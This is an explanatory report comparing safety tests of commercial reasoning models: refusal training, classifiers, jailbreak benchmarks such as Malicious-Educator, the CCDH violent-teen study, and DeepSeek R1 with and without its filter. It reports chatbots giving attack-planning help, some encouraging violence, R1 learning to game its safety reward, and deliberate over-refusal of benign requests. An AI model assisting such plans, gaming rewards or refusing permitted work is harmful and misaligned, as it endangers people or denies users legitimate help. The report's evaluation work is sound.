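# How well commercial reasoning models resist requests for harmful or criminal plans

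## How a reasoning model comes to answer or refuse a harmful request

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all offer such models to the public. People use them to write software, check contracts and study for exams, but some also ask for help with fraud, violence or weapons. To prevent the models from giving that help, developers train them to decline, use separate programs to screen conversations, and check users' accounts. Since early 2025, companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups have published tests of these safeguards. The results vary widely between models, and between tests of the same model.

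OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September, describes how reinforcement learning teaches models to reason. A model attempts many problems, receives higher scores for better attempts, and gradually picks up habits such as trying another strategy or catching its own mistakes. The text it writes as it works is its reasoning trace. A service can show users the whole trace, show a summary or hide it. OpenAI argues that reasoning also makes its models safer, because they can work through the company's rules before they answer.

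Refusal training is the safeguard built into the model itself. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. People, or another AI system following written principles, then rate the model's answers, and those ratings serve as the reward in further training. This process changes how the model behaves but leaves most of what it knows in place, so a model that declines to discuss a poison still has whatever it learned about poisons from its training text. Further training on a few dozen harmful questions and answers is sometimes enough to undo refusal training.

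### The model and the service built on it

Most customers use a model with safeguards added to it. Anthropic, for instance, sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5.1 and gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations.

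A page of instructions can change how often a model responds harmfully. Anthropic tested this model on harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, with the production classifiers and monitoring switched off. The model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer website claude.ai. The website adds a system prompt, a standing text that Anthropic places before every conversation and that includes safety instructions. This prompt cut the share of harmful responses by a factor of about eleven, with no change to the model's weights.

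The gap can be even wider when a test uses jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, without its outer safeguards on a set of attack prompts about high-risk biology, and the model refused 5.8% of them. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI attacked the same model with its safeguards in place and found no universal jailbreak, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The difference between these results doesn't measure how much protection the classifiers add, because the two tests used different attacks and different standards of success, and OpenAI's prompts came from attackers built to beat earlier GPT models. But it would be misleading to quote either result as the safety of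 "GPT-5.6 Sol" without saying which safeguards were switched on.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A company that hosts such a model can add its own classifiers. Someone who runs it privately has no filter on the input or output, and no account that anyone could close. The only safeguard left is the refusal training, which anyone with the weights can weaken by training the model further. The developer's only other option is to leave dangerous material out of the training text in the first place, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this has limits because so much scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses.

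### One request on its way through a hosted service

When a user of a hosted service asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, a classifier may be the first thing to examine the message. A classifier is a separate model, usually smaller, that reads the input, the trace or the output and can block it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. According to its customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks also cover stored memory, files and web search results, so a request can be blocked because of text that someone else wrote.

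When a classifier flags a biology request, the service sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to a malicious user, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The user sees a notice and then an answer labelled with Opus 5's name. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If users have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to Opus 5 themselves.

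Reading every message closely would be slow and expensive, so large services screen in two steps. OpenAI starts with fast classifiers that only check whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then reasons about the content of the conversations they flag. For cybersecurity, Anthropic starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with larger classifiers. It used a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

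If nothing blocks the request beforehand, the model begins its reasoning trace. Refusal training starts to have an effect here, since the model may work through the developer's rules and decide to refuse, though it may also decide to answer. If a service shows the full trace, the user could see harmful details there even when the final answer is a refusal. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI monitors the model's activations as it generates text. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the output while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the output or stops it for good.

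Users often see little of a model's reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra through the API, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks any request meant to extract a Fable model's reasoning, and no other model answers instead.

The final answer can be a refusal, complete help or something in between. Anthropic reports that, in tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. When asked for a drug dose, it declined to name one but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counts many of them as failures, although a good number of them actively discouraged drug use.

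The answer then goes through output checks. OpenAI's slower model identifies which category of threat, if any, a response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses. Because the user sees the answer as it is generated, a block can cut it off after they have already read several sentences.

Developers also monitor how people use their accounts over time. OpenAI worries less about a single response that gets past one safeguard, because it expects that a person building a biological weapon would need tailored help repeatedly. An account that keeps asking can go to automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor it more closely, switch it to a stricter setting, restrict its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. Anthropic lists similar measures in its usage policy, from warnings and throttling to termination, and adds that a block does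 not by itself indicate a violation. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may involve the police in severe cases. Much of this is invisible to users until they receive a warning or a feature stops working.

These layers cover some crimes better than others. OpenAI's two-step system looks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, and the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models cover cybersecurity, biology and some kinds of AI development. A request for a burglary plan falls outside both lists, so stopping it probably depends far more on refusal training, the system prompt and account review than stopping a question about a virus does. OpenAI also has a safeguard for violence and self-harm that combines warning signs from several conversations, because a single message seldom reveals the intent in such cases.

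### Harmful plans, harmful facts and dual-use questions

A harmful fact is a single piece of information that could help someone commit a crime, such as the toxicity of a common chemical or the weakness of a type of lock. Such facts are often in textbooks. A harmful plan is a selection of these facts, ordered and adapted to a goal. It covers what to obtain, what to do first, how to avoid notice and what to change when a step fails. The person asking may already have access to every fact in the plan and lack only the skill to put them together.

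Plans are therefore harder to screen than facts. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes users who combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. A classifier that examines one message at a time can approve every step. It is also easy to block a request by mistake, since a user may use alarming words to ask only for a well-known fact.

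Many questions are dual-use, meaning that people with good or bad purposes might ask them in the same words. A police trainer preparing a class on burglary and a burglar planning a break-in might both ask a model how thieves choose a house. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider the plausible reasons behind a request, how severe and how reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether the information is freely available anyway. Anthropic also tells them never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. By that reasoning, a model should probably answer the question about thieves but refuse to apply the answer to a named person's house.

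In some fields, developers set a fixed rule for which requests to allow. Fable 5.1's safeguards allow users to search for security flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled software, which Anthropic regards as more often an attacker's technique. This rule inevitably blocks some honest researchers. Another approach is to find out who is asking. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw by using it. The model completed 2.4% of them under standard access and 92% for verified defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, so the lower figure reflects the access rules as much as the model.

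### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Tests of safeguards mostly report one of two rates:

- attack success rate = responses that gave harmful help ÷ attempts
- refusal rate = responses that declined ÷ attempts

The two figures do not necessarily add up to 100%. In an invented example, two models each receive the same 100 harmful requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 60 | 60 |
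| Gives harmful help | 10 | 35 |
| Does neither | 30 | 5 |
| **Refusal rate** | 60% | 60% |
| **Attack success rate** | 10% | 35% |

Model A's attack success rate is lower than the 40% that subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would give for both models, because Model A often produces answers that neither refuse nor help. These answers misinterpret the question, stay vague or offer safety advice. Subtraction can also understate the success rate when a response refuses at first but then helps, as Fable 5.1's responses sometimes did.

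Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, counts both outright blocks and "soft" refusals, which are responses that do not substantively answer the prompt. If all 30 of Model A's in-between answers were soft refusals, counting them would raise its refusal rate from 60% to 90%.

The judge that sorts the responses can be a person, a rule or, most often in large tests, another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats the judge as a stand-in, often a highly imperfect one, for the criteria the testers had in mind. Judges' errors can be large enough to reorder a ranking.

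However accurate its judge is, a study needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors for Google's models, an attack succeeds only if the monitor fails to flag it and the judge finds the response harmful when measured against the original request. The comparison with the original request matters because rewording a request to get it past a monitor can make it harmless, and answering a harmless question is not a breach.

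Definitions of a universal jailbreak also differ. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires answers to all eight of its target questions, in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and its testers found no attack that achieved this in over 1,700 hours of trying. An attack that drew such answers to seven of the eight would meet the first definition but not the second. "No universal jailbreak found" can therefore describe rather different levels of protection.

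A model can score perfectly on refusals by refusing everything, so careful tests also measure over-refusal, or declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. SecureBio's figures show this kind of trade-off. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. On questions like SecureBio's, a biologist would have about one harmless question in 21 blocked, up from one in 100.

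### How hard the tester tries

A direct request states the harmful aim openly and uses no trick. Anthropic's 16-area test mainly uses such requests, and recent models do well on tests of this kind. A fixed set of attack prompts is harder to resist. Testers collect or generate jailbreaks once and give every model the same ones, which makes results easy to compare but favours models released after the set. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the biology prompts, for example, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that gain surely reflects training against similar attacks. To check whether the improvement carried over to other attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

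An adaptive attacker, human or automated, reads each reply and changes its approach. OpenAI's version talks with the model over several turns. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so results depend heavily on how many attempts a test allows. This type of test comes closest to what a determined criminal would do, but it is also the hardest to repeat exactly because no two attacks go the same way.

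None of these rates measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. A judge may correctly mark a response as harmful even if a library book or an older model would have helped just as much. Anthropic proposes to rate the severity of jailbreaks partly by uplift, with a low score where widely available tools already provide the same capability. Its fallback system relies on the same comparison. Fable 5.1 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 on most of its interfaces. Anthropic concludes that the public version of its strongest model gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8, but this holds only as long as the classifiers catch the requests.

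## Two tests that asked chatbots for criminal or violent plans

In 2025 two groups asked commercial chatbots for help with crimes, using little or no trickery, and many of the chatbots gave it most of the time. A team centred on Duke University presented its requests as teaching material. A campaign group working with CNN posed as teenagers who had hinted that they wanted to hurt people. Both tests found large differences between companies' products, though some of the differences come from how the testers chose their questions.

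### The Malicious-Educator benchmark

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Malicious-Educator, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 50 requests for criminal plans. The team came from Duke University, the consultancy Accenture and National Tsing Hua University, and collected all the data at Duke. The paper appeared in February and was also the team's final report for an OpenAI programme that gave outside safety testers early access to the o3-mini model.

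The requests cover ten areas: economic crime, violence, drugs, copyright, human trafficking, self-harm, cybercrime, terrorism, trespassing on critical infrastructure and sexual crime. The user always claims to be an instructor training a group such as police officers, criminology students or software engineers, and asks for neutral information about how criminals operate today. A full answer has four parts: an overall scheme, the steps for carrying it out, a realistic worked example, and an explanation of why the scheme works from the criminal's point of view. The team worded the requests to rule out crime prevention as the main subject, because models readily fall back on prevention advice.

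The main tests took place in January 2025. The team used OpenAI's o1 and o1-pro through the ChatGPT website, with five paid accounts in the United States, because the website has more users than the API, and more varied ones. They used the API for o3-mini. They asked o1 and o3-mini each question ten times, and o1-pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking five times.

An attempt failed and scored zero if the model refused outright or kept talking without giving any harmful content, for example by comforting a user who had asked about self-harm. A ChatGPT model rated how harmful the responses were, on a scale up to 5.

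| Model | Attempts | Harmful answers | Average harm score, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 500 | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| o1-pro | 250 | 1.2% | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 500 | 8.4% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 250 | 79.2% | 3.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 250 | 91.6% | 4.28 |

o1's rate of 0.8% is four harmful answers in 500 attempts. Kuo and colleagues also give refusal rates of 98% or 99% for o1, around 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and under 10% for Gemini. These rates are close to 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so they probably include some responses that avoided the question without refusing it.

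The harm scores in the table average over every attempt, including the zeros. Dividing a model's score by its share of harmful answers gives the average for those answers alone, about 4.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.7 for Gemini. The judge usually rated these models' harmful answers close to the top of the scale. It didn't do so automatically, since the harmful answers o1 gave under an older jailbreak averaged only about 1.6.

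Results varied a good deal by subject. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 92% of the cybercrime requests but 57% of those about violence. Gemini gave them for every request in five areas, including terrorism and drugs, and for 60% of those about self-harm. The overall averages give a copyright question the same weight as a question about terrorism, which matters when judging danger. DeepSeek-R1's answers also varied by language. It gave criminal strategies when asked about school shootings in English, but typically gave advice on prevention when asked in Chinese.

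### How much the ranking depends on the questions

Kuo and colleagues wanted requests so dangerous that any responsible model would refuse them, even from a teacher. They checked whether their requests qualified by seeing if o1 refused them, and they justify using o1 by saying that OpenAI leads in safety standards. A request that o1 tended to answer therefore had little chance of getting into the set, so o1's score of 99% is nearly worthless as a measure of how it handled criminal requests in general.

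If the team had instead kept only the requests that DeepSeek-R1 refused, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored close to 100%, and o1 might well have scored lower than it did. Using o1 as the check probably also raised the scores of o1-pro and o3-mini, since OpenAI trained them and o1 to similar standards.

DeepSeek-R1's poor result is harder to explain away. It answered four out of five requests, although they weren't impossibly subtle: a commercial model on sale that same month could recognise them and decline almost every time. The benchmark can't show how large the gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would be on requests selected without using either model.

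The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini avoids this problem, because neither model served as the check. But it rests on only 50 questions. Five attempts at one question resemble each other, so 250 attempts carry much less information than 250 different questions would. On the most cautious view, each question counts as a single observation, and the 95% margin of error for DeepSeek-R1 is

1.96 × √(0.792 × 0.208 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

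or about 11 percentage points either way. Gemini's margin is about 8 points. The gap between the two models is 12 points, so their order could plausibly change with another 50 questions. It also depends on how one counts. Both models gave at least one harmful answer to 48 of the 50 questions, so a user willing to ask five times would have got about equally far with either.

The numbers within single areas are very small. The published percentages imply that the benchmark has only two questions on sexual crime. DeepSeek-R1's best result, 40% in that area, therefore comes from four harmful answers in ten attempts. All three of o1-pro's harmful answers came from the same two questions.

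OpenAI's policy allowed general, neutral and informative answers about harmful topics for reasonable educational purposes, provided that the model discouraged misuse and left out specific details. A teacher could therefore get a legitimate answer about how a type of fraud works. The prompts in Malicious-Educator call for exactly the details that the policy excluded, so o1 had good reason to refuse. But it could also have complied with the policy by describing the crime in general terms, and an outright refusal isn't obviously better than that. Google and DeepSeek set their own policies, yet the benchmark judges their models by a standard taken from a competitor's model. This would be a bigger problem if their models had given mild, general answers, but harm scores near 5 make that unlikely.

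Kuo and colleagues report no results for harmless teaching requests, so their test can't show whether o1 distinguished dangerous lessons from legitimate ones or was cautious about the whole subject.

### Changes between January and February 2025

The team repeated the test on o1 in February and found that it had become significantly less safe in several areas. They show the change in a chart but don't state the rates. They suspect that competition from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January, led OpenAI to trade some safety for better reasoning and lower costs. The timing fits, but they give no other evidence. OpenAI might have changed the model, the system prompt or a filter, and someone testing through the website can't tell which.

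The user's apparent location also had a substantial effect on o1's safety, which the team tested by connecting through proxy servers that make a user seem to be somewhere else. They caution that a proxy address isn't the same as really being in another place, and that ChatGPT could take up to a day to register the change. They also noticed subtle differences in how strictly ChatGPT checked requests on two of its paid plans. The 99% refusal rate is therefore specific to one month, one country and one type of account. Anyone who repeated the test on "o1" a few weeks later might have got a noticeably different rate without making any mistake.

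The paper also presents a jailbreak that raised the share of harmful answers to between 94.6% and 100% on all five models.

Newer models have since replaced all five, so none of these rates describes a current product. The results are now most useful as a record of how much companies' refusal training differed in early 2025, soon after reasoning models reached the public. At the time, DeepSeek's service sometimes showed a harmful answer and then removed it.

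### The CCDH and CNN study

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, worked with CNN's investigations unit to test ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*.

The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Engadget also cites a Pew Research finding that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported that the tests took place in the United States and Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations of politicians, and bombings of political parties or synagogues.

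None of the fictional teenagers claimed to have a legitimate reason for asking. Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* describes conversations that began with signs of distress, moved on to past attacks, and then turned to targets and weapons. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers also planted clues about motive, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women. A chatbot that kept track of the conversation would have had plenty of warning before the user asked about a location or a weapon.

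CCDH counted a response as assistance if it gave "actionable information" about locations or weapons, according to Greenberg's *8 Out of 10 AI Chatbots Can Assist in Planning Violent Attacks*. It scored discouragement separately. A chatbot was counted as discouraging violence only if it recognised the violent intent and warned the user about safety, morality or the law, according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*.

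The study analysed 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot if they were split equally. Its key findings, which a blogger copied into *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* (Collecting My Thoughts), give exact rates for only four of the ten chatbots. In the table below, "or less" marks an upper limit inferred from the rate in the next column.

| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused | Discouraged violence |
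|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | Not consistently |
| Meta AI | 97% | 3% or less | Not consistently |
| ChatGPT | More than half | Less than half | Occasionally |
| DeepSeek | More than half | Less than half | Occasionally |
| Gemini, Copilot, Character.AI, Replika | More than half | Less than half | Not consistently |
| Snapchat My AI | 46% or less | 54% | Not consistently |
| Claude | 32% or less | 68% | 76% |

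The ten chatbots assisted in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Gizmodo reports that 76% of responses to the American accounts assisted and 20% refused, so about 4% did neither.

The averages also allow an estimate for the chatbots without exact rates. If 75% of the 720 responses gave assistance, 540 did. Perplexity and Meta AI gave 142 of these, and Claude and My AI together gave at most 56. The other six chatbots must then have given at least 342 assisting responses out of 432, or roughly 79%. "More than half" therefore understates how often that group assisted overall, although individual chatbots in it could be well above or below the average.

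Discouragement was even more concentrated, with Claude producing about 55 of the roughly 86 responses that tried to talk the user out of violence. The other nine chatbots did so in about 5% of their responses on average.

Claude's two rates also show why CCDH was right to score discouragement separately from refusal. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of responses but refused in 68%, so at least six of its 72 responses warned the user without refusing. These responses would look safe if CCDH had counted only warnings, and a refusal rate alone would not reveal them. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), citing CNN's account of the tests, also describes some chatbots offering crisis-line language along with help.

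Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, and no other chatbot in the study did so as explicitly. Gizmodo notes that the testers spoke to one of its personas. This was a realistic test because people use Character.AI largely to talk to invented characters, but the persona may have shaped the responses as much as the underlying model did.

My AI's place among the safer chatbots is less secure than the headline suggests. It refused in 39 of its 72 responses, or 54%. If four of those refusals had been assistance instead, "8 in 10" could have become "9 in 10". The margin of error on the 54% would be about 11 or 12 points even if all 72 responses were independent, and responses within a scenario surely resemble each other. The Irish Examiner's statement that My AI "persistently refused" is too strong, because nearly half of the chatbot's responses weren't refusals.

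### Which of these chatbots were reasoning models

In its key findings, CCDH names the products it tested but not the models behind them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all offered reasoning models by late 2025, but their apps also had faster modes that answered without a long chain of thought, and CCDH's key findings don't specify which mode produced each response. There is no particular reason to assume that companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika used reasoning models. The study is good evidence about the chatbots a teenager might use on a phone, but it can't show whether reasoning made any of them safer.

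Gizmodo describes My AI as "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning that Snapchat adds its own interface and instructions to OpenAI's technology. Yet My AI refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT assisted more than half the time. Snapchat may have used a different OpenAI model from the one in the ChatGPT app, which could also explain the difference. The results are still consistent with Anthropic's finding that a system prompt can greatly reduce harmful responses from the same model.

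### What the companies replied

OpenAI called the study flawed. According to Engadget, OpenAI and Google said they had introduced new models since the tests, and Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem.

Gizmodo found the study's scope and statistical rigour limited but still considered the results striking. Eighteen scenarios can't represent every way a violent person might talk to a chatbot. The key findings also include no harmless conversations for comparison, so they don't show how often the same chatbots refuse ordinary questions about schools or hunting rifles. These weaknesses affect some conclusions far more than others. A sampling error of ten points could move My AI across the 50% mark, but Perplexity's 100% would still be a poor result.

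The study also tested only responses, not the safeguards that act on accounts over time. According to Security Management, OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company did not refer the case to the police because it believed the violations didn't show "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. A few short conversations on test accounts can't show whether account review would eventually have caught the fictional teenagers, but the Tumbler Ridge case gives little reason to rely on such review.

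The reply that newer models have replaced the tested ones is accurate, so the rates do not describe current models. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, was still using the "8 in 10" figure in testimony to the New York City Council in October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026) reported. He also told the council that CCDH's tests had found worse results from a new model that OpenAI had claimed was safer. Only repeating the same 18 scenarios on the newer models would show whether they do better.

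Tests of later versions give some reason for doubt. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They coaxed the chatbots into helping, so the test doesn't show how the chatbots would have answered a plain request. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a terrorism safety test by the group Tech Against Terrorism.

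### A full plan and a campus map

The two studies use very different standards for help. Malicious-Educator calls for a complete criminal plan with steps, an example and a rationale. In the CCDH study, one useful piece of information about a place or a weapon is enough. ChatGPT, for instance, gave campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence. Other chatbots gave politicians' office addresses or advice on choosing a rifle. Much of this is easy to find elsewhere, and counting it as help does not show that it would help a real attacker.

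Applying one study's standard to the other would change the results a great deal. A campus map has no scheme, no steps and no rationale, so it would fall far short of Malicious-Educator's standard. CCDH's assistance rate of 75% therefore doesn't mean that chatbots wrote attack plans three quarters of the time. Ahmed writes in the report that a user can move "within minutes" from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan. If the danger builds up over several answers, as this suggests, a rate per response may understate the problem, because a user who gets a location from one answer and weapons advice from the next has more than either answer contains. The published rates don't show how many conversations gave users both.

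The lower standard makes sense given the conversations. Nearly everyone who wants a map of a school has a harmless reason, but giving one to a user who has just expressed interest in attacking a school is harmful. CCDH's test therefore measures whether a chatbot connects a bland question with what the user said earlier. In Malicious-Educator, by contrast, the user gives a respectable reason for a plainly harmful request. A model passes only if it treats a detailed crime plan as dangerous no matter who claims to need it.

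A product can easily manage one of these and fail the other. Refusal training that reacts to criminal content would catch a request for a trafficking scheme but might let through a question about a building's layout. OpenAI's results fit this pattern. Its o1 model refused almost every Malicious-Educator request in January 2025, while ChatGPT assisted in most of CCDH's conversations at the end of the year. The models, questions and scoring all differed, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI's safeguards got worse in between. DeepSeek did badly in both tests, but its 79% in the first and "more than half" in the second measure different failures, so their average would have no clear meaning.

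## DeepSeek's models from R1 to V4-Pro

DeepSeek's R1 answered about four in five of the requests for criminal plans in the Malicious-Educator test, but that figure doesn't separate the model's behavior from the effect of any filtering by DeepSeek. People can use R1 through DeepSeek's website and API, where the company can filter what they see, or run the published weights without that filter. DeepSeek has measured how much difference the filter makes.

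### R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the filter, which the company calls a risk control system. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. V3 checks the exchange against eleven safety standards, and the system uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

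Because the check comes after the answer, users of the website could read or screenshot a harmful answer before a refusal replaced it. OpenAI pauses suspicious output, which avoids some of this problem but makes honest users wait.

To test R1, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from ethnic prejudice to drug trafficking, and translated them into English, which gave 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test it combined these questions at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judge and sorted the responses into three groups:

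- unsafe: the answer falls short of ethical and safety standards
- safe: the answer is relevant, acknowledges the risk and cautions the user
- rejected: the model gives an irrelevant refusal, or the risk control system blocks the exchange

| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, direct question | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
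| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

Under jailbreaks, adding risk control moved R1 from the worst unsafe rate in the table to one of the best. Nearly all of the improvement came from blocking. R1 itself rarely refused under attack, and the share of safe, informative answers fell from 12.2% to 8.4% with the filter on. DeepSeek counts a block by the system as a rejection, so the 87.3% rejection rate may include answers that a website user could have read before they disappeared.

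Oddly, the filtered service did better against jailbreaks than against plain questions. About one in 20 of R1's unsafe answers got past the filter in the jailbreak test, compared with one in three in the direct test. Jailbreak prompts may contain more of the listed keywords, which would send more of them to the reviewer, and the reviewer's instructions warn specifically about manipulation. DeepSeek used a fixed collection of templates, so the 4.3% is not an estimate of how often someone would succeed by adapting their attack to the filter.

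The figures for o1, Claude and GPT-4o already include any filters their developers apply, so the fair comparison is with R1 with risk control. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning models rely more on outside filters than other models do. Its data support this for R1, but for o1 it is guessing from a high rejection rate.

DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this holds only for its service, which uses risk control. With risk control, 6.6% of R1's answers in this area were unsafe, its best result in the test's four broad areas. Without risk control, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model DeepSeek tested.

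The results of DeepSeek's test in 50 languages also call for caution. R1 scored 85.9% with risk control and 74.2% without, and DeepSeek calls the lower score a moderate level of safety. But DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer, so a model that rejected every question would have scored 80%.

### R1 and V3 on HarmBench

R1 and V3 grew out of the same base model, which makes V3 a natural comparison. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave both models 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses. It flagged 30.0% of R1's as harmful and 18.0% of V3's. The published percentages are enough to work out the number of requests in each category:

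| Category | Requests | R1, harmful | V3, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 17 (50.0%) |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 (12.1%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| General harm | 21 | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |

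R1 gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, and half of these were about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Without that category, R1's rate would have been 27% and V3's 20%. R1 was therefore far less safe than V3 in the category where a harmful answer could matter most, and slightly less safe or no different elsewhere. The category's 28 requests are too few to estimate R1's rate precisely (the 95% range is roughly 28% to 65%), but the difference between R1's 13 harmful responses and V3's one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

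Marjanović and colleagues find the result unsurprising because R1 had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek did give it some, using a reward model to score R1's answers during reinforcement learning. The company trained the reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled as safe or unsafe. But R1 received these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek found that with more steps the model learned to game this kind of reward. R1 and V3 therefore differ in both safety training and reasoning, and the HarmBench gap alone can't show which difference caused it.

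The study also included two much smaller open-weight models. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave one harmful response to 200 direct requests, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 27. A developer can clearly train a model to refuse direct requests and still publish its weights. But with jailbreaks that R1 had written, all four models gave harmful responses to between 66% and 76% of the requests, and Gemma did no better than R1. R1 was only 6.5 points worse than V3 in that test, while the gap was almost 50 points in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test. How much less safe R1 appears than V3 evidently depends heavily on the choice of attacks.

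Even the direct HarmBench results depend on the setup. When DeepSeek ran the benchmark without risk control, it rated 42% of R1's final answers unsafe, and 65% when it also counted the reasoning trace. DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge and, unlike Marjanović and colleagues, included copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. R1 handled the copyright requests badly.

### The US government's tests in 2025

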